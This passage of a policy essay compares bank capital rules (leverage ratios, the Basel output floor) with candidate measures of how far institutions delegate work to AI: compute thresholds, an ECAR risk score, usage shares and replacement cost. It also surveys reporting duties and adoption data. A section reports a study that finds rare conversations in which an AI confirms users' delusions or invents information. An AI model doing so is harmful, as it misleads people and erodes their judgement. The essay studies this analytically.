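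*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined the role of size more closely, using 417 failures among 7,686 American commercial banks between 2008 and 2012. Yang measured each bank's capital ratios a year ahead and controlled for bad loans, earnings, funding and the local economy. Among the largest 10% of banks, adding the leverage ratio to a model that already contained the risk-weighted ratio improved the fit significantly, but adding the risk-weighted ratio to a model with the leverage ratio did not. The reverse was true for the other 90%.

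The pattern matches Haldane and Madouros's, but the practical difference between the two ratios was small for large banks. Fifty-five large banks failed, so Yang used each model to pick the 55 most likely to fail. Yang's picks were right for 29 banks using the model with the risk-weighted ratio and for 30 using the model with the leverage ratio.

"Large" also means something different in the two studies. Only one of Yang's failed banks had assets above $10 billion, because the government rescued most of the largest banks that got into trouble, and Yang counts rescued banks as survivors. The study is therefore mostly about regional banks. Yang suggests that big banks' internal models may have hidden their risks, but the American rules for such models were aimed mainly at banks with more than $250 billion in assets, so the models can hardly explain failures among much smaller banks. More complicated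 loan books are a likelier reason. Yang's suggestion fits the very largest banks better, since Yang's charts show their risk-weighted ratios rising after the mortgage crisis broke in 2007, even as their unweighted ratios continued to fall.

Estrella and colleagues found that, one or two years ahead, the leverage ratio predicted the bank failures of 1989 to 1993 about as well as the risk-weighted ratio, but that the risk weights helped more over longer periods. They suggested using the leverage ratio as an easily calculated early signal alongside more elaborate measures.

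None of these studies makes a good case for relying on one ratio. Haldane and Madouros would put the leverage ratio first for the largest banks, or at least give it equal standing with the risk-weighted ratio, while Yang would keep the risk-weighted ratio in the lead. Using both helps because banks can game them in opposite ways. A bank can satisfy a leverage ratio by replacing safe assets with risky ones, which lowers its risk-weighted ratio, and it can satisfy a risk-weighted ratio by accumulating assets with low weights, which lowers its leverage ratio. Moving exposures off the balance sheet can get around a simple leverage ratio, though Basel III's version counts many of them. An AI regulator who relied on a single score could expect similar attempts to game it, and a second, cruder measure would be useful for the same reason.

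### The output floor

The Basel Committee responded to low model estimates by limiting how far they could reduce a bank's capital requirement. The BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) announced an "output floor" of 72.5%. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with the models its supervisor has approved and once with the regulators' standard weights. It must then use the first total or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher, as KPMG's *Basel Committee revised standards on the output floor* (2017) explains.

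For example, if the 1988 weights stand in for today's more detailed standard weights, the business bank has risk-weighted assets of 45 under its own model and 85 under the standard weights. The floor is 72.5% of 85, or about 61.6, so the bank has to use 61.6 instead of 45.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% | Ratio with capital of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 85 | 6.8 | 5.9% |
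| Bank's own model | 45 | 3.6 | 11.1% |
| Own model with floor | 61.6 | 4.9 | 8.1% |

The bank still passes, but only just. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes the floor in *Basel III reform* as a 27.5% cap on the capital that banks can save by using models. The floor is useful because supervisors don't have to find the fault in a model with thousands of parameters. But it doesn't correct the standard weights, so if those are too low for mortgages, the floor is too low as well. Haldane and Madouros thought in 2012 that floors would be helpful but insufficient, because the complicated models would remain in use.

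Countries have also applied the floor unevenly. The EU is phasing it in until 2032, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*, and Britain will phase it in between 2027 and 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. Britain had delayed its rules by a year while it waited to see what the United States would do, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. American regulators fought hard for the floor in the negotiations, but their March 2026 proposal leaves it out, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *US blows the floors off Basel III*.

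The American proposal limits banks' use of their own models in another way. For market risk, banks would use a standard method by default. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), they could use their own models only on trading desks for which supervisors had approved them. If the proposal becomes law, banks with identical balance sheets could report different capital ratios in Frankfurt, London and New York, even though their capital would absorb the same losses.

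## Candidate units for measuring delegation to AI

To limit dependence on AI as bank supervisors limit borrowing, a regulator would need to measure how much work and how many decisions people have delegated to it. Bank supervisors can compare capital with risk, add it up across firms and require more of it, and capital also absorbs losses. For AI, the candidate units range from the computing power behind a model to the cost of managing without it. Most of them measure only exposure, which corresponds to the assets in a bank's capital ratio, and nothing that corresponds to the capital.

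### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10^25 operations. An American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares such thresholds with the American rule that puts banks with assets of $250 billion or more under closer supervision. Both kinds of rule use a crude measure of size to decide who faces stricter requirements.

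Compute is appealing because a developer can count it before anybody uses the model, but outsiders find it harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, often has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch AI puts at 1.5 × 10^25 could easily be on either side of the EU's threshold. Regulators are not much better placed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures reported by companies and have no independent technical means of checking them.

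The EU's threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023 and was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The article also requires the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August.

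By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the 10^25 threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only briefly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months, so a tenfold increase takes roughly 20 months. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

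Training compute is a poor guide to how deeply institutions depend on a model, as Hacker and colleagues argue. This is the main weakness, and updating the number would not fix it. If a ministry goes from asking a model occasional questions to letting it decide every application, the model's training compute stays the same. Inference, the computing a model does in use, would increase, but *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing compute thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to inference. Inference would also be a poor guide, because writing a long story can take more computing than refusing a pension application.

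The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring reach by the number of people who interact with a model directly. They worry that a slight political or cultural bias, repeated across millions of conversations, could shift what a society believes, even if the model is far from the most capable. Counting users would help with that problem, but it would not distinguish 10,000 firms that use a model to tidy up emails from 10,000 that let it choose whom to hire. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave the context of use out of their study.

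Compute works fairly well as a substitute for capital in one respect, since a regulator can raise or lower a compute threshold. Unlike capital, though, it does not absorb losses. Regulators can add compute up, but the total measures how much computing went into training, not how much people rely on the results.

### Effective Compute-at-Risk

Mehta's proposal weights compute by what a model is able to do and touch. Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, is the score that estimates how much damage a misaligned model could cause:

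ECAR = C × A × R

- C is the model's effective training compute.
- A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that cannot act on its own scores 0, and the most autonomous system seen in the industry so far scores 1.
- R is its reach, also from 0 to 1. It reflects the share of other systems and users that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, which an AI company uses internally as a research agent. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools, remembers earlier work and can carry out long tasks, but it cannot release code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it also writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, which raises R to 0.15. The result is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25 weighted operations.

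The company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it, though it would not have on the central estimate. Using the upper values gives companies a reason to disclose more.

Model X also does badly on the other two scores. Testers spent 1,680 hours trying to break it, but the company's own staff did 1,200 of them. After weighting, only 588 hours count towards the minimum of 1,000. Its score for consistent behaviour under attack is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The company has to cut off the model's access to the product pipeline until an independent audit, isolate it more tightly, stop adding users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

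This is a sensible way to decide which models need attention first. It has a serious flaw as a measure of delegation over time, because A and R are relative to the current frontier. Suppose a regulator could measure autonomy as the hours a system works without anyone checking it, and reach as the number of other systems it can change. The table shows what happens if both grow tenfold across the industry.

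| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised hours, most autonomous system | 10 | 100 |
| Unsupervised hours, Model X | 7 | 70 |
| A for Model X | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Systems affected, most widely deployed model | 1 million | 10 million |
| Systems affected, Model X | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| R for Model X | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ECAR for Model X | 3.15 × 10^25 | 3.15 × 10^25 |

Model X now works ten times as long without supervision and can change ten times as many systems, but its ECAR is the same. If Model X had not changed while the rest of the industry advanced, A would have fallen to 0.07 and R to 0.015, and its ECAR would have fallen to a hundredth of its earlier value.

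The moving scale keeps up with the industry, which Mehta presents as an advantage, but it would also hide a proportional increase across all models. If bank supervisors had measured each bank's borrowing relative to that of the most indebted bank, every bank could have doubled its borrowing before 2008 without changing any bank's score. Only C is free of this problem, so ECAR would still rise if newer models took more compute to train. But a company can give an existing model more tools, longer tasks and less supervision without training it again. Mehta wants the coordinator to recalculate a model's score whenever its reach changes, which would detect one model's reach growing faster than the others', but not all of them growing at the same rate.

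The obvious fix is to set the scale at a base date, as statisticians do with a price index. If today's frontier stayed at 1 permanently, Model X would later have an A of 7 and an R of 1.5, and its ECAR would rise a hundredfold. But this requires a real unit of autonomy, and the hours in the table are made up for illustration. Mehta's A is a judgement about tools, memory and network access, so a model scored 0.70 is not necessarily twice as autonomous as one scored 0.35. Multiplying the factors and adding up the results across companies assumes that it is. Mehta suggests standard tables for assigning the values, partly to stop companies from gaming them as banks gamed risk weights. Those tables would make evaluators more likely to agree on a score, but they would not make the steps on the scale equal.

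Even a repaired ECAR would cover only part of exposure, because it estimates the harm a model could do if it acted against its users' interests but not what those users would lose if the model stopped working.

### Shares of output, decisions and spending

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the economy rather than the models, by tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest indicators such as the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and the complexity of legislation as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand it. They offer these as directions for research and give no formulas, and each economic indicator requires some difficult choices.

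AI's share of GDP looks like the best candidate for a common unit because it is in money, but when prices change, the result depends on how the AI work is valued. A statistician could defensibly value the work at what firms spend on it or at what people would have charged to do it. Suppose firms spend $10 billion a year on AI work, its price falls by 90%, and they respond by using five times as much. Their spending falls to $5 billion, so AI's share halves by the first method but rises about fivefold by the second.

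The share of major decisions is closer to what worries Kulveit and colleagues, but it is harder to count. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 decisions about a company's suppliers and staff, and a manager approves all of them, one a minute. A count based on who signed would attribute none of these decisions to AI, although it may have determined all 100. A regulator could count how often the manager changes a recommendation, but a low number might mean either that the manager has stopped thinking or that the recommendations are good. Decisions also differ too much in importance to add up. Closing a factory and changing the brand of printer paper would each count as one, unless somebody defines "major" or weights decisions by the money involved.

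Unsupervised spending avoids some of these problems. A workable definition would be the payments an AI system makes without a person approving each one. These payments can be added up, and a regulator or company board can cap the total. But the definition would include much that few people have in mind. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms have already handed some trading and logistics choices to algorithms, and automated share trading, if counted, could outweigh everything else. The measure would also miss decisions that involve no payment, such as refusing a benefit claim or placing a patient further down a waiting list.

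Kulveit and colleagues concede the more basic difficulty that many of the systems they would like to measure have no external reference point. A bank's capital has a natural zero, below which the bank is insolvent, but nobody knows what it means for AI systems to make 30% of a country's major decisions, or whether 60% would be twice as bad. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to separate AI that makes people more capable from AI that displaces their influence. A doctor who uses AI to find tumours she would have missed could have the same usage figures as one who signs whatever the software suggests.

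### Usage, task length and levels of autonomy

AI companies can see at least part of that difference, because they can see how people phrase their requests. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which covers use of the company's Claude models, reported in September 2025 that "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a complete task, had risen from 27% to 39% of the total. But in a sample from February 2026, collaborative use was slightly higher than in the previous November, both in the Claude app and among customers who connect their own software to the model (Anthropic, 2026).

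These are shares of conversations with one company's models, not shares of the work done in an economy, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an office handles 100 tasks in a chat window and delegates 40 of them completely. It then moves those 40 into an automated process that runs without chat, and completely delegates 15 of the remaining 60. The chat data would show delegation falling from 40% to 25%, even though the office now delegates 55 tasks instead of 40. Anthropic reports chat and automated use separately, which helps, but someone would still have to combine the two and add the figures from every other AI company.

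A wider measure is the range of work people use AI for. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 49% of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks. This figure is cumulative. It counts every task that has appeared in the data, however rarely anyone uses Claude for it, so it would not fall if people went back to doing the work themselves. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company that summarised Anthropic's June edition, about half of some 9,700 Claude users surveyed said that AI could already handle at least 50% of their work tasks. Their answers describe what they could delegate rather than what they do delegate, and the survey covered only people who already used Claude.

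The evaluation group METR also measures what people could delegate, by task length. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model managed tasks of about an hour, and the figure has risen steeply since. Unlike Mehta's A, an hour of skilled work stays the same when the frontier moves, so task length could serve as a fixed scale for one part of autonomy. But it doesn't measure how much people actually delegate. A tax office is unlikely to hand over its assessments at a 50% success rate, and a hospital may keep a person in charge of a task that AI has been able to do for years.

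Other researchers sort systems into levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Levels like these are useful in rules, and the AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. However, the levels are ranks, so their average can be misleading. An agency with 100 tasks at the first level and 100 at the fifth has the same average as one with 200 at the third, but in half of the first agency's tasks a person only watches.

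A regulator could use these measures to decide which institutions to examine more closely, much as rapid growth in lending draws attention to a bank. None of them provides a fallback when AI fails.

### Replacement cost

Another candidate is replacement cost, the time and money an institution would need to do a task to an acceptable standard if the AI system were no longer available. Bank regulators already use a similar idea for derivatives. If the other party to a contract defaults, the bank may have to replace the contract at current market prices, and regulators count that cost as part of the bank's exposure.

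In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced a set of basic measures, which it produces by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. One is task complexity, which Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) describes as the estimated time a person would need without AI. Adding up those hours would give a rough measure of the work that AI has taken over, and the total would not fall just because AI became cheaper.

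But the estimate assumes that a suitable person is available immediately. If a firm dismissed its translators two years ago, a contract with eight hours of translation work might take three months, because the firm first has to find a translator. The time needed for people to take over the work therefore has at least two parts, the hours of work and the delay before anyone can start. Institutions that need the same number of hours can face very different delays.

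### A hospital and a tax office

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 1,000 scans a day, and a tax office uses the same model to check 1,000 returns a day. A person would need half an hour for each scan or return. The hospital and the tax office look the same by training compute, number of tasks, hours of human work replaced and, if they pay the same price, spending on AI. Staff at both review none of the routine cases.

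The hospital has kept enough radiologists in practice to take over most of the work immediately, and a staffing agency can supply the rest within five days. The tax office has let most of its assessors go and would need 180 days to hire and train new ones. The figures are invented, and for simplicity we assume the shortfall stays constant until full service returns.

| | Hospital | Tax office |
|---|---|---|
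| Work that AI does each day, in staff hours | 500 | 500 |
| Staff hours available on the first day without AI | 400 | 50 |
| Share of the work covered | 80% | 10% |
| Days until full service returns | 5 | 180 |
| Daily cost of doing all the work by hand | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Backlog after one day | 200 scans | 900 returns |
| Backlog when full service returns | 1,000 scans | 162,000 returns |

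The tax office looks far more exposed than the hospital when measured by the number of days or the size of the backlog. The hospital looks more exposed when measured by daily cost, but only because radiologists earn more than tax assessors. A patient can die because a scan is late, whereas a late tax return usually just delays a refund.

Comparing the two institutions with a single number would require an exchange rate between their backlogs. Suppose a regulator decides that an unread scan is as bad as 50 unchecked returns. After a one-day outage, the hospital's backlog equals 10,000 returns and the tax office's is 900, so the hospital is more exposed. After 180 days, the hospital's backlog equals 50,000 returns, because it stopped growing on the fifth day, and the tax office's is 162,000. The ranking has reversed, although neither institution has changed. In this example, any exchange rate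 between 4.5 and 162 returns per scan produces the same reversal.

So a single number can rank the two only for a stated outage, even if everyone agrees on how bad a late scan is. Bank stress tests work this way, since each assumes a specific recession. A regulator could ask every important institution what would happen if it lost its main AI supplier for 30 days, and compare the answers using an agreed exchange rate. The ranking would be useful for planning, as long as nobody mistook it for a general measure of dependence.

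The share of the work that an institution could cover without the AI, 80% for the hospital and 10% for the tax office, is the closest candidate to a capital ratio. The denominator is exposure, and the numerator is capacity that absorbs part of a failure. A regulator could set a minimum share and raise it. The minimum would also protect against failures that nobody had predicted, since the radiologists can step in whether the model has broken down, become too expensive or started giving bad advice, as long as somebody notices the bad advice.

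But it does not add up across institutions as capital does. A dollar of capital can cover a loss on a mortgage or a business loan, whereas a radiologist cannot take over from a tax assessor. The total can mislead even within one profession. The hospital's five-day recovery depends on an agency having radiologists to spare. If that agency can supply 1,000 hours a day, it can fill the gap for ten such hospitals, each short of 100 hours a day. As in a fire sale, the problem arises when many institutions must act at once. If 50 hospitals lose the same model on the same morning, they need 5,000 hours a day, and four-fifths of the gap remains.

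Replacement cost also misses part of gradual disempowerment, because it measures only whether people could take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because institutions need their work, and people may be able to do the work without being needed for it. A tax office with a full staff of assessors in reserve would score very well, even if the AI system had made every decision for ten years and nobody in the office had any say in how it did so.

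### Several indicators instead of one

A regulator could use several measures instead of a single unit. For each institution, it might record the share of decisions that no person reviews, the share of work that staff could cover on the first day of an outage, the number of days until full service returns, and how many similar institutions rely on the same supplier or reserve staff. The first measure covers AI's influence, the next two cover fallback, and the last covers the risk of institutions failing together.

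Bank supervisors already do something like this. They require banks to meet separate minimums for the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and liquidity, so nobody needs to decide how much liquidity is worth a point of capital. Minimums for AI could be set the same way within one line of work. A health regulator could require hospitals to cover 80% of urgent scans on the first day, and a finance ministry could give its tax office 60 days to restore full service, without agreeing on a common scale. Regulators could also track each indicator over time. If the share of work that hospitals can cover fell from 80% to 50% across a country, the drop would be clear. It would not disappear as it does in ECAR, because a hospital's measure does not depend on what other hospitals are doing.

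The list is less useful for comparing sectors. A regulator can rank two institutions without weights if one is worse on every indicator, but neither the hospital nor the tax office is worse on every indicator once the list includes the harm from a day's delay. A regulator would have to rank them to set a surcharge for the most dependent institutions, modelled on the one for large banks, and so would a government deciding where to pay for reserve staff first. Both would need to decide how many tax returns to count as equal to one scan, and how long an outage to assume.

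## What regulators can observe about banks and about AI dependence

A health regulator can require hospitals to cover 80% of urgent scans without AI only if it can find out how many scans each hospital could cover. Bank supervisors get comparable information about banks from accounts, standard reports, inspections and market prices. Much of it exists because lenders want their money back and so keep records of their loans, but when an institution starts to rely on AI, no one has a similar reason to record it.

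### How supervisors look inside a bank

Suppose Bank A lends 10 to Bank B. Under double-entry bookkeeping, A's cash falls by 10 and its claims on B rise by 10, while B's cash and debts both rise by 10. The loan therefore appears in both banks' accounts, and a supervisor who has both can compare them. If B reports owing A only 4, at least one of the banks is wrong. The supervisor can also see how a failure could spread, since A would fail too if it had capital of 5 and B repaid nothing.

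Banks report these figures in standard returns, which use the same items and definitions for every bank. Some returns cover individual loans. The biggest American banks report every commercial loan facility above $1 million to the Federal Reserve, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). Italy's central credit register covers the debts of households and firms, which helps supervisors add up what one company owes to several lenders.

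A bank can file a misleading return, as the German banks that reported low default rates did, so supervisors also inspect banks. They read a sample of loan files, check that the collateral exists, and judge whether the bank should already have recognised a loss.

Market prices give regulators a separate, daily measure of a bank's risk. Bondholders lose money if a bank fails, so they demand a higher return when they think failure is more likely. A rough estimate of the yearly chance of default is the bond's extra yield over a safe government bond, divided by the share of their money that investors expect to lose in a default. If the extra yield is 1.2 percentage points and the expected loss is 60%, the estimate is 2% a year. If the extra yield rises to 6 points, the estimate is 10%. This method can overstate the danger because investors also want to be paid for bearing risk, or understate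 it because they may expect a government rescue. The estimates also tend to be low in a boom, which is when Crockett warned that risk builds up.

### Where the view ends

Before 2008, $60 trillion of bank-like business, known as shadow banking, sat outside the banking rules in firms that did not file bank returns. A bank could set up a separate vehicle that borrowed short-term to buy mortgage bonds. The bonds then did not appear on the bank's balance sheet, even if the bank had promised to lend to the vehicle in an emergency. Paech adds that when short-term funding froze, the losses spread through money-market funds that held trillions more. Mendonca and Baily (2026) note that several agencies shared responsibility for regulation and none had a complete picture.

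Regulators now measure the nonbank sector, but their data have gaps. FSB (2025) put the size of the nonbank firms that may pose bank-like risks at $76.3 trillion, but also reported "severe limitations" in the data on private credit. Private credit is lending by investment funds and other nonbanks directly to companies, mostly medium-sized ones, and it totaled between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Banks also lend to these funds. Official data show about $220 billion in these credit lines, while commercial data suggest the total could be more than twice as large.

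The FSB describes several reasons for the gap:

- Authorities have no common definition of private credit, and the EU's standard form for investment funds has no category for private credit funds.
- The EU form lists only a fund's five largest instruments one by one, and many loans have no standard identifier that would let a supervisor match them across lenders.
- Funds generally report only what they hold directly. If a fund owns a stake in another fund, the loans inside the second fund do not appear.
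- Some countries have the data but cannot legally share them, even with the FSB.

*FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) reports that data-sharing rules also hamper efforts to monitor hedge funds in government bond markets. The Federal Reserve is only now adding private credit to its national record of who owes what to whom (Stefanescu, 2026, *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States*).

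First Brands, an American maker of car parts that filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, shows how debt can stay hidden even when many professional lenders are involved. The company disclosed $6.1 billion of debt on its balance sheet and another $2.3 billion of financing off it, according to Gelb's *First Brands* (2026). A lender who read only the balance sheet would have missed more than a quarter of the total. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026) reports that a former executive has admitted falsifying accounts and pledging the same collateral twice. The company's founder and his brother deny wrongdoing and have pleaded not guilty.

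Comparing accounts does not reveal double pledging. Suppose a company borrows $80 million from each of two lenders and offers both the same $100 million of unpaid invoices as security. Each lender correctly records an $80 million loan backed by $100 million of collateral, but together they have lent $160 million against the same $100 million. A supervisor who compared the loans would find nothing wrong, and would have to compare the invoices to detect the problem.

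The FSB found that some of the links between banks, funds and insurers in First Brands and similar cases became fully apparent only after the companies defaulted. But markets absorbed the losses without much strain, and the bank lending to private credit funds that authorities can identify is less than 0.5% of bank assets. Supervisors can still see banks themselves fairly well. They see less where a lender files a different form, or none, and where no authority can combine the information from the forms.

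### What AI developers have to report

In the United States, the main reporting duties for AI developers come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and requires the larger developers to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must report an incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

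Regulators will learn more about dangerous models from these laws, but very little about who depends on AI, because the duties fall on developers and concern safety. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, and injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

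Suppose a state agency lets a model decide every claim for unemployment benefits and dismisses the staff who used to decide them. The agency has nothing to report under SB 53 because it isn't a developer, and the developer has nothing to report because the model works as intended. If the model went offline for a month, the outage alone would not count as a critical safety incident, no matter how many people went without benefits.

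### Surveys of AI adoption

Financial regulators have done more than most to find out who uses AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collect data on AI adoption, usually by surveying financial firms. Most of these exercises are voluntary, so the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none do so more often.

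The answers are also hard to compare. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. A regulator counting the banks that rely on the same supplier could therefore miss some. Only a few authorities ask how important an AI application is to the firm. The FSB doubts that surveys alone could establish this, because it requires understanding how the AI fits into the firm's operations.

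The FSB's later work has focused on other issues. In October 2026 it published 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, had written to finance ministers in August to warn about frontier models. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, he was mostly worried about cyberattacks and about countries without effective procedures for releasing such models.

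Outside finance, the best official sources are general business surveys. The US Census Bureau publishes results from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, making it one of the most frequently updated sources on AI use. According to the FSB's 2025 description, the Bureau asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months.

A yes-or-no question, like a count of users, does not distinguish light use from heavy use. An insurer would give the same answer whether AI edited its letters or decided every claim. Once most firms have adopted AI, their dependence on it could grow several times over with little change in the survey result. The survey also counts each firm once and covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, so the result could fail to show heavy use by a few very large firms among thousands of small ones.

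In an essay for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann propose something closer to a bank return. Authorities would record AI use in each division of a financial firm, such as lending or risk management, including the type of system, how it was trained and who supplied it. This would show which firms share a supplier, but not whether anybody checks the system's decisions, unless the authorities also asked about that.

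### What one company's logs contain

AI companies hold their users' conversations, a record that no survey can match. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the study, and Raymond Douglas, another of its four authors, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

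The study examines individuals rather than institutions. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

- Reality distortion, which is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or invents information.
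- Value judgement distortion, which is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion, which is severe if the user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life.

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of disempowerment potential. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability and dependence on the AI. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, it looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message the AI wrote.

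| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Evidence of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Evidence of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about health and wellness | About 5% |
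| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The severe forms are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The ratings are less precise than the decimals suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a mix-up between moderate and severe as agreement, and the scale has only four levels. The filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

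In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. In most cases where users had acted on a false belief, they kept believing it. A regulator who waited for complaints would therefore miss many people affected.

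The researchers expect their figures for actual harm to be a lower bound because, for privacy reasons, they looked at one conversation at a time, and a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to say so. Anthropic's logs do not record what a person does on a competitor's service or what happens after the conversation ends. If a manager asks Claude to rank 30 job applicants, the transcript contains the ranking but does not show whether the manager read the applications, whether a colleague overruled the choice, or whether the firm could still hire people without help.

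The results are even less informative about how much work people have delegated. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. A company that left all its programming to Claude might barely show up in the results, because the study counts losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. That definition is reasonable for a study of individuals, but a regulator would need a different one to assess what would happen if the company lost access to Claude.

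### Delegation without a counterparty

A bank that lends money wants to know what else the borrower owes, because it could lose the loan. First Brands's lenders failed to find out in time, but they had a strong reason to try, and the company had to disclose its debts when it went bankrupt. A firm that sells access to an AI model has much less reason to ask how much a customer depends on the model, because the customer usually pays in advance or each month, and a dependent customer is unlikely to leave.

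A town hall might use AI to edit letters one year and to decide housing applications the next, on the same flat-rate subscription.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Housing applications | 500 | 500 |
| Applications decided by staff | 500 | 0 |
| Software cost in the town's accounts | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Revenue in the AI company's accounts | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The buyer and the provider of an AI service both record the payment, and the figures match, but neither set of accounts shows when the buyer goes from using the AI to edit letters to using it for housing decisions. Charging by use would not help much, since 500 housing decisions might take no more computing than a year of editing letters.

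The town might never have decided to delegate anything. Perhaps the housing officer at first read every file and used the AI's recommendation as a second opinion, then read only the difficult files, and by the end of the year was approving whatever the AI suggested. This change required no new contract or signature, and if the officer used a personal account, the town would not have an invoice either. Even an honest officer would struggle to say when the AI began making the decisions, and the official record still lists the officer as the decision-maker in all 500 cases.

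The applicants have the most to lose, but they are badly placed to report the change because each receives only one letter and can't tell how the town reached the other 499 decisions. A bank's creditors are better placed, because each can tell when the bank misses a payment.

### No market price for dependence

Dependence on AI companies, like the dangers Mehta wants to score, has no market price, and the prices that do exist may make growing dependence look safe. When a bank takes on too much risk and investors notice, its borrowing costs rise. If no town hall in a country could function without one company's model, that company could charge more, and its shares would probably rise. An employer that replaced its staff with AI might also find it easier to borrow, because a lower wage bill would raise its profits.

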